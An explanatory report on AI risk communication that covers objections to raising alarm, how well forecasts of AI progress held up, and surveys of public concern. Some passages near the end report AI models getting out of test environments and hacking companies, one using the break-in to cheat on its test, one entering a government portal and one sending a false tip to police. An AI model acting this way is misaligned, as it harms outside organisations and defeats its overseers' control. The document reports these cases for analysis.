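Short forecasts make the problem worse. Even on Paul Christiano's stark forecast, superintelligence will probably not arrive within a year, and if it doesn't, many people would remember the warning as a mistake. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm that does. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the danger comes within five years, and that an alarm now would raise the chance of an adequate response to it by 40 percentage points. The alarm would then add 12 points to the overall chance of an adequate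 response (0.3 × 40). In the other 70% of cases the alarm is premature, and it would have to reduce the chance of an adequate response later by more than 17 points (12 ÷ 0.7) to do more harm than good. If the chance of early danger is only 10%, a loss of about 4 points is enough. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefit of a head start if the danger comes later, but they show why people with long timelines worry more about false alarms.

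### Pressure on the wrong target

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah opposes efforts to slow AI partly because the most careful companies might be the ones that slow down. If the public demanded limits on the computing power of companies building AGI, the limits might bind companies that talk openly about AGI and employ safety teams, but miss companies that dismiss the idea and say they are only making powerful tools. Shah also worries about overhang, the build-up of unused computing power and know-how during a slowdown.

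Shah also doubted that a mass campaign would teach people the right lesson. In an informal test in 2022, Shah asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on AI alignment, and only two gave an argument that Shah did not consider clearly flawed. A common flaw was failing to explain why a larger model would stop doing what its users wanted when existing models mostly did. A public that had absorbed the vaguer message that AI is unreliable might insist on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons but ignore the general-purpose models that worry safety researchers more.

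Katja Grace answers that badly aimed rules still slow an industry down, because obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work well. This is a fair answer if any delay is enough. But it doesn't address Shah's concern about who gets delayed, and rules that restrict products but not research could leave the most capable systems running inside companies.

Anton Leicht (2025), in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, expects that trying to build a popular movement would make the policy debate worse, because safety advocates could not control the forces they mobilized. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) replies that advocates may need a broader base to get what they want. Yudkowsky seems to have moved towards the second view. In 2022 he expected the public to be "toothless" against the heads of AI companies, but in 2025 he and Soares published a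 book for general readers.

A possible compromise is for the public to force politicians to deal with AI while specialists write the rules. But politicians under pressure may prefer a simple, popular measure to the one specialists recommend.

### Polarisation

Climate change is the usual example of a warning that split the public. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a 2023 post written for people working on AI safety, cites research by Deborah Lynn Guber on party polarisation over global warming. As the evidence grew stronger and experts converged, about half of the public became substantially more sceptical that humans were responsible. The post attributes this to the social benefits of sharing the beliefs of the people around you. Once a belief marks someone as being on one side, people on the other side look for reasons to reject it, and further evidence does little to persuade them.

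The post described it as an opportunity that most people did not yet hold strong views about AI and that their views did not follow party lines. It advised campaigners to show respect and not to overstate their certainty. Someone who announces a 99% chance of doom may be reasoning correctly from particular assumptions, but most listeners will decide the speaker is crazy before hearing those assumptions.

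By mid-2026, AI had not split Americans along party lines as climate change had. Opposition to new data centres came from both parties, and in June Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders both proposed that the public should own stakes in AI companies. But campaigners could cause such a split through their choice of audience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends starting with two groups that are easy to mobilise. One of them, the "World Guardians", leans socially progressive and worries about climate change more than most people do. If its members join first, AI safety may start to look like a progressive cause.

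### Drawing money and rivals into the race

Anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity also advertises how powerful AI could become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reason to enjoy crediting someone who warns about AI with accelerating it, but he was also in a position to know about OpenAI.

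*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk increases investment in the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries, but offers little evidence that the talk causes the investment. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford (and is not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan), gives a more specific example in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026). He describes the scare over the software flaws found by Claude Mythos as free publicity for Anthropic before a public offering.

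Warnings probably attracted more money when few investors had heard of AGI. Companies can now show investors products and revenue, so another warning is unlikely to attract much more. The effect on rival governments is a more serious concern, and it depends on what the warning emphasises. In Grace's arms-race game, each country should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%. If publicity doubles the prize without changing leaders' view of the danger, that threshold rises to 63%. A warning that the builders themselves will lose control discourages building, because it raises the estimated chance of disaster.

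### Distraction from present harms

The best-known statement of this objection is a 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A committee of Britain's House of Lords accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out, but similarly said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

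*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such narratives distract the public. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 and had 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

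Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, so some effects would look significant by chance. The last column shows which effects remained significant after a correction for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
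|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed (p = 0.051) |
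| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, of causing immediate harm as well. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which the larger third experiment did not reproduce. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

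This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people care less about present harms. But participants could rate every harm highly, whereas a legislature has limited time and a research funder has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, therefore treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

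The two causes can also work together. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, organised a London march in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. The two groups turned out in equal numbers.

### Whether talk of extinction moves people

About 300 people took part in that march, which was the largest protest ever held specifically about the risks of AI, according to PauseAI UK. Over the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Some campaigners see the contrast as confirmation that people act on threats to their water, electricity bills and families but are unmoved by talk of extinction.

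*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025 by researchers from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, makes the fullest case for this view. It draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, but 60% worried that it would disrupt relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

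The researchers then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs did best on average, followed by children, and existential risk came last. The paper's summary puts existential risk last among all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

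The paper concludes that campaigners should begin with jobs and children, then direct the resulting pressure towards laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, might lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. The paper acknowledges that such a campaign might stall at age limits for chatbots. Leading on jobs also has a problem, because people in the paper's focus groups cared a great deal about their work but rarely saw the threat to it as political, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

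Forced choices show which messages people prefer, but not whether the least popular one has any effect. Social Change Lab, a British research group, came closer to measuring action in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group's earlier funding proposal, had outlined experiments with eight conditions. The trial scored each harm by how willing people were to act after reading about it. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction was a weak theme in both the British and American results, but the strongest theme differed.

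Part of the problem may be vagueness, which campaigners can fix. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, even though it was fictional and the others came from news reports. A large-scale danger can therefore be made concrete. The campaign against nuclear weapons also drew crowds by warning of a threat to everyone's life. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that people in the 1950s and 1960s remembered Hiroshima and the bombing of their own cities, and that AI has no equivalent.

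Concern about AI nevertheless rose in 2026, within months of the paper's publication. This counts against the paper's strongest suggestion, that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction risk, but only to the extent that people were worrying about catastrophe and not about jobs or electricity bills. The psychological theories behind that suggestion were applied to AI by inference and not tested. The rise also doesn't show that extinction messages work, because AI became much more capable over the same months and people may have been reacting to what they saw it do. The rise therefore weakens the paper's psychological claims more than its practical advice.

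Arguments about extinction can persuade at least some listeners. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

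Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The effect was strongest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

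The survey had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, though the survey was anonymous. The survey shows that an hour of argument can move interested newcomers, at least immediately afterwards, but nobody measured whether they later wrote to a politician.

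### Whether the threat is real

Jerry Kaplan argues in Persuasion that superhuman AI poses no special danger. If he is right, there is nothing to raise the alarm about, and all these objections matter less. He accepts that AI can be dangerous and wants governments to develop the independent expertise to monitor, test and approve the most powerful systems. But he rejects three assumptions behind the fear of superintelligence.

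He argues that intelligence is a loose collection of skills, so it is meaningless to say that a machine has surpassed human intelligence. He expects self-improvement to level off, as almost every process does. A programmer can cut a web page's loading time from ten seconds to a tenth of a second, but can't make the page load before someone asks for it. He also sees no evidence that computers have goals beyond their instructions. He points out that OpenAI had disabled the safeguards of the model that hacked another company in 2026, and had told it to look for complex ways to attack. The model used the break-in to cheat on its test, then finished its task and reported the results.

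Kaplan also thinks alarm has a downside. AI could help develop vaccines, and self-driving vehicles could prevent most of the more than one million road deaths each year. He sees no way to ban superintelligence without stopping all advanced research, since no clear line separates the two and data centres have many uses.

Kaplan's most important argument is about goals, and the OpenAI incident only partly supports it. The model did not form ambitions of its own, but it pursued its assigned goal by attacking a company that was not part of the test. Kaplan would call this a bug, but Russell worries that a much more capable machine could do enormous damage through this kind of bug without wanting anything for itself. Kaplan's other two arguments are weaker. An AI that can hack or do research better than people is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it more intelligent, and self-improvement could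 level off far above human ability.

Kaplan's point about benefits is stronger against a broad ban than against a halt to building more powerful systems. He says the current, early wave of AI is already transforming research at Stanford, and people could keep using those systems during such a halt.

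## How accurate past forecasts of AI progress have been

An alarm raised today is more likely to be false if superhuman AI is decades away, so it matters whose forecasts deserve weight. Since 2022, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. That is a reason to distrust forecasts that superhuman AI is far off, but a weaker one than it seems.

### Surveys and tournaments up to 2022

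The AI researchers who answered the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, looked like excellent forecasters for several years. Alexander checked their median dates for 32 milestones, such as beating the best human players at a given game, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Of the milestones he could score, the researchers had put six too early and six too late. They expected AI to write a high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right.

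AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the new respondents expected and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away. They also expected AI to reach the level of a poker world champion in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

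Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If "about six years" is the natural answer for a problem that seems hard but solvable, then people who gave that answer in 2016 would look accurate about something that happened in 2023, while people who gave it in 2022 would look far off. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away.

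Experienced forecasters did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
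| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green energy, so general pessimism about technology does not explain these misses. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that Metaculus forecasters in an earlier tournament had also underestimated progress on AI tests, even with prize money at stake.

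### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd scored the forecasts he and others had made over the previous 18 months. Several came from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
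| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

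Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, but still much too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised a development in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd blames two mistakes. The first was often picking a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. The second was misreading low scores. When scores double at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so AI can score very low on a test shortly before mastering it.

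Most of the growth in AI time horizons that a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected in 2026 had already happened before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The increase was sudden partly because of METR's publication schedule.

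The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. AI did it 28 years before that date, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that when AI Impacts asked in 2023, the answer was 27 years, or about 2050. The predicted date therefore moved later during a year of rapid progress, much as Alexander's account of fixed distances would suggest.

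LEAP's experts came closer, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Counting substantial help made the condition easier to meet. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

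### A group that did better

Not everyone was too slow. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 what would happen by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts' level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
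| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, small software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These respondents predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly. Months later, most LEAP panellists expected a lower score than that for the end of 2026. The respondents were an unusual group, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, typically five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did.

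The results suggest that people who follow AI closely predict its progress better than general-purpose forecasters, at least a year ahead. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored no better than the rest, so the results don't support early dates for superhuman AI over later ones.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a good test of forecasting accuracy because it predicted specific numbers for specific months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measure had progressed relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule. Their overall figure was about 0.65 in February 2026, and by July they had raised it to about 0.75 using more data.

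The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they added some months and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

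The predictions behind the single figure varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October, while the scenario had a leading company passing that mark in June. The best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. Progress on METR's time horizon was on schedule compared with the team's model, but a third too slow compared with the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

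The result also depends on how the authors combined the measures. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. When Lifland and colleagues regraded the scenario in August, they reported a range of 70% to 90%, but they had dropped some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The rise from February therefore does not by itself show that AI progress sped up.

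The scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well, but its account of mid-2026 did not, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The worst numerical error was in the forecast of how much the public would care about AI, though Lifland and colleagues wonder whether they chose a poor measure of it.

In February and again in August, the authors judged that AI was speeding up AI research much less than the scenario had predicted. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate for Anthropic that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's help with research cannot have changed that much in three months, so some of the swing must come from poor measurement. This is unfortunate, because the forecast of runaway progress depends on this quantity more than any other.

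### Where forecasters were right or too fast

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on GDP or total employment by now, and they were right. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

Company leaders' boldest dates have mostly failed. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September. Four were wrong:

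- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had considered almost impossible.

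The score of one in five is less damning than it sounds, because the ledger's predictions were deliberately chosen for being the loudest, and a missed deadline counts the same whether the forecaster was off by a year or a century. Amodei's forecast, unlike Musk's, has held up better than the verdict suggests, since by October 2026 AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind. Any list of expired predictions is also skewed toward early dates, because a forecast of superhuman AI by 2025 can fail in 2025, but a forecast of 2050 can't prove too early until 2050.

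### From test scores to dates

Forecasts of test scores have mostly underestimated AI progress, with SWE-bench Verified as the main exception. This is some reason to think that the surveys of AI researchers also predict AGI too late. Respondents put a famous mathematical proof 28 years too late, so their date for automating everything does not deserve much trust.

But these errors share one cause, which is that forecasters underestimated how well large language models would work and how quickly they would keep improving. That made their forecasts wrong on many tests at once. If the next obstacle is something else, such as learning from scarce data in fields with slow feedback, forecasters may not underestimate progress on it in the same way.

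Forecasters' accuracy over a few years does not show whose long-run forecasts to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. Forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive are no easier to check this way, because people who agree about next year's AI test scores can disagree about what those scores mean. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil expects full automation later than Lifland does and thinks test scores are a poorer guide to it.

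Benchmarks may overstate how useful AI is in practice. RE-Bench is meant to track AI's ability to do AI research, but its seven tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas a real project may involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Dwarkesh Patel has observed that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is an exception. It has grown faster than either group forecast, and customers who pay $100 billion a year presumably find the models useful.

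AI systems may eventually make better forecasts than people do. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems already match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy falls as questions become more unusual, and the question of when superhuman AI will arrive is very unusual.

Extending the recent trend is probably the best way to forecast AI progress over the next year or two, since few human forecasters have beaten it. This method gives a date for AGI only if someone knows what level of the trend corresponds to AGI, and the camps in the timelines debate disagree about that.

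### Whether forecasters overreact to news

Individual forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave through January 2026. The April 2026 row is calculated by applying the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

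| When they gave the date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Other people who published several dates revised them in much the same way. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 many moved them later. Those who revised their dates in the first months of 2026 moved them earlier again. They were mostly watching the same models and graphs, so their similar revisions are weaker evidence than independent ones would be.

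Revising a forecast is not in itself a mistake. But a good forecaster's revisions to the probability of AGI by a fixed year should be unpredictable, because anyone who expects to raise that probability next month should raise it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly to new evidence, and frequent reversals suggest that they are reacting too much. This reasoning does not strictly apply to revisions of the median date.

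Lifland's forecasts show signs of both underreaction and overreaction. He moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would have been one in 32, so he was probably too slow to accept how fast AI was improving. Later in 2025 he postponed the date by four years, partly because of corrections to his team's model, and in 2026 he moved it earlier again. That looks more like overreaction, but one reversal in each direction is weak evidence.

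His latest change is the most dramatic. Lifland and colleagues show that in August 2026 he gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. By November he thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. METR's report was the largest single reason. If METR is right about the speed-up at Anthropic, a big change was appropriate, because Lifland's team had considered such a speed-up very unlikely. If METR's estimate is too high, he will have moved his forecast by years because of one report.

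Kokotajlo's forecasts have been steadier than headlines about his changes of mind suggest. From December 2022 to April 2026, his median stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. Planners could reasonably use that whole range and give less weight to where his median fell in a particular month.

### What 2027 could reveal

Observations are most useful when the camps expect different results, and they will seldom disagree about another high test score. LEAP's median expert did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success until 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. If Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 proves right and the trend continues, AI will pass eight hours in the spring of 2027. The panel would again have underestimated progress, but this would not refute someone who doubts that software tests represent other work. Weak GDP growth will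 not help decide between the camps either, because nearly everyone expects it.

Four other observations would be more informative:

| What to watch | If superhuman AI is close | If later dates are right |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | Rises well above twice the old rate as AI takes over more research | Levels off or falls back as experiments, chips or ideas run short |
| Pace at other companies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind show a similar, measurable speed-up | The speed-up stays mostly at one company |
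| How many colleagues researchers would give up to keep their AI | Approaches all of them | Stays near the 40% that OpenAI's researchers gave, or rises slowly |
| Work with little data and slow feedback, such as management | Improves soon after AI research does | Lags far behind coding and mathematics |

The question about colleagues is especially useful because the definition of a superhuman AI researcher uses the same choice. Companies could ask it every few months, with no AI at all as the comparison. If the answer kept rising, that would give some warning before AI reached the superhuman level.

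The milestones themselves provide a less even test, because reaching one on time would shift the odds more than missing it. Suppose one camp gives a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and the other gives 2%. Its arrival by then would shift the odds by a factor of 25 towards the first camp, while its absence would shift them by a factor of only about two towards the second (0.98 ÷ 0.5). One year without such AI would therefore weaken but not refute the case for very short timelines, and several in a row would weaken it much more. The AI Futures Project expects the superhuman AI researcher first, so that milestone provides an earlier check.

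A deliberate slowdown in AI development in 2027 would invalidate most of these tests, so the dispute might not be settled that year as expected.

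## How public concern about AI risk changed after 2022

People can become alarmed about superhuman AI long before anyone settles when it will arrive. Americans have become more worried since 2022, but how much more depends on the measure. The share who name AI unprompted as a likely cause of human extinction has risen about fivefold. General concern about AI jumped in 2023 and had hardly changed by mid-2026. In July 2026, still almost nobody called AI the country's most important problem.

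### Unprompted awareness

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the results of all five surveys in which the group asked Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. About 300 people answered each survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In samples this small, the share naming AI can move several points by chance alone, so the table gives a 95% margin of error for each change.

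| Survey | Named AI | Change, in points | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 ± 4.7 | Only just |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 ± 5.5 | No |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 ± 6.3 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 ± 7.2 | Yes |

The margin of error for a change from share *p* to share *q* is 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/300 + *q*(1 − *q*)/300]. For the latest rise, from 24% to 34%, the margin is 7.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise from 12% to 15% is well within its margin, so awareness may not have changed between those two surveys. The total rise of 27 points is far too large to be due to chance.

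The Observatory also thinks awareness is growing faster, though it calls this conclusion more speculative. Awareness grew by about 5 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025. If the latest survey came nine months later, awareness has since grown by about 13 points a year. But the difference between those rates has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is not yet clear from the data that growth has sped up.

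These margins of error cover only chance differences in who took part. People who sign up for paid online studies may follow technology more closely than most Americans, and the Observatory does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The trend is more reliable than the level because the question and method stayed the same.

In Britain, YouGov (2023) found a similar early rise with an easier question, which let people choose up to three items from a list of possible causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later. No other cause gained support over those 15 months, but AI remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). Britons were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

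In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. The Observatory's figure for AI that month was higher, at 12%, because its respondents could name three causes.

### Concern when pollsters ask

The longest consistent American series on concern comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned:

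| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Almost all of the rise in public concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The changes since then are small enough that sampling error could explain them, as the latest survey alone has a margin of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Enthusiasm has kept falling slowly, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

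Opinion may have changed even though this line is flat. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The question is also about AI in daily life, so someone who finds chatbots useful at work could fear superintelligence and still feel excited on balance.

Overall figures can also hide changes within a group. In a Gallup (2026) survey with Bentley University, 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024. No other age group's figure rose as much in the last year. Pew's data also show growing concern among young adults, which Park (2026) links to jobs in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

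### The incidents of summer 2026

Pew finished its latest survey a few weeks before AI companies began to disclose that their models had hacked other organisations. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, lists the main cases for the Associated Press:

| Date the public learned | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | A system under test got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw |
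| 30 July | Anthropic | Models hacked three organisations during cybersecurity exercises |
| 5 August | Meta | A model reached the internet from a misconfigured test and hacked a company |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini had hacked three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords |
| 24 September | OpenAI | An agent had entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June |
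| 25 September | OpenAI | Agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways |
| 9 October | Anthropic | A model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July |

Several of these events happened between May and July, but the public could react only after hearing about them. A June 2026 poll therefore measures opinion before the public knew of the incidents, even though some had already happened.

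The seven reported cases were also not all independent. One testing company, Irregular, ran the tests behind the Google and Meta hacks, and it linked Meta's case to a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Critics of the industry blamed many of the incidents on the companies' poor security. The models remain a concern because they attacked real organisations once the barriers failed, but several of the frightening stories came from one faulty arrangement.

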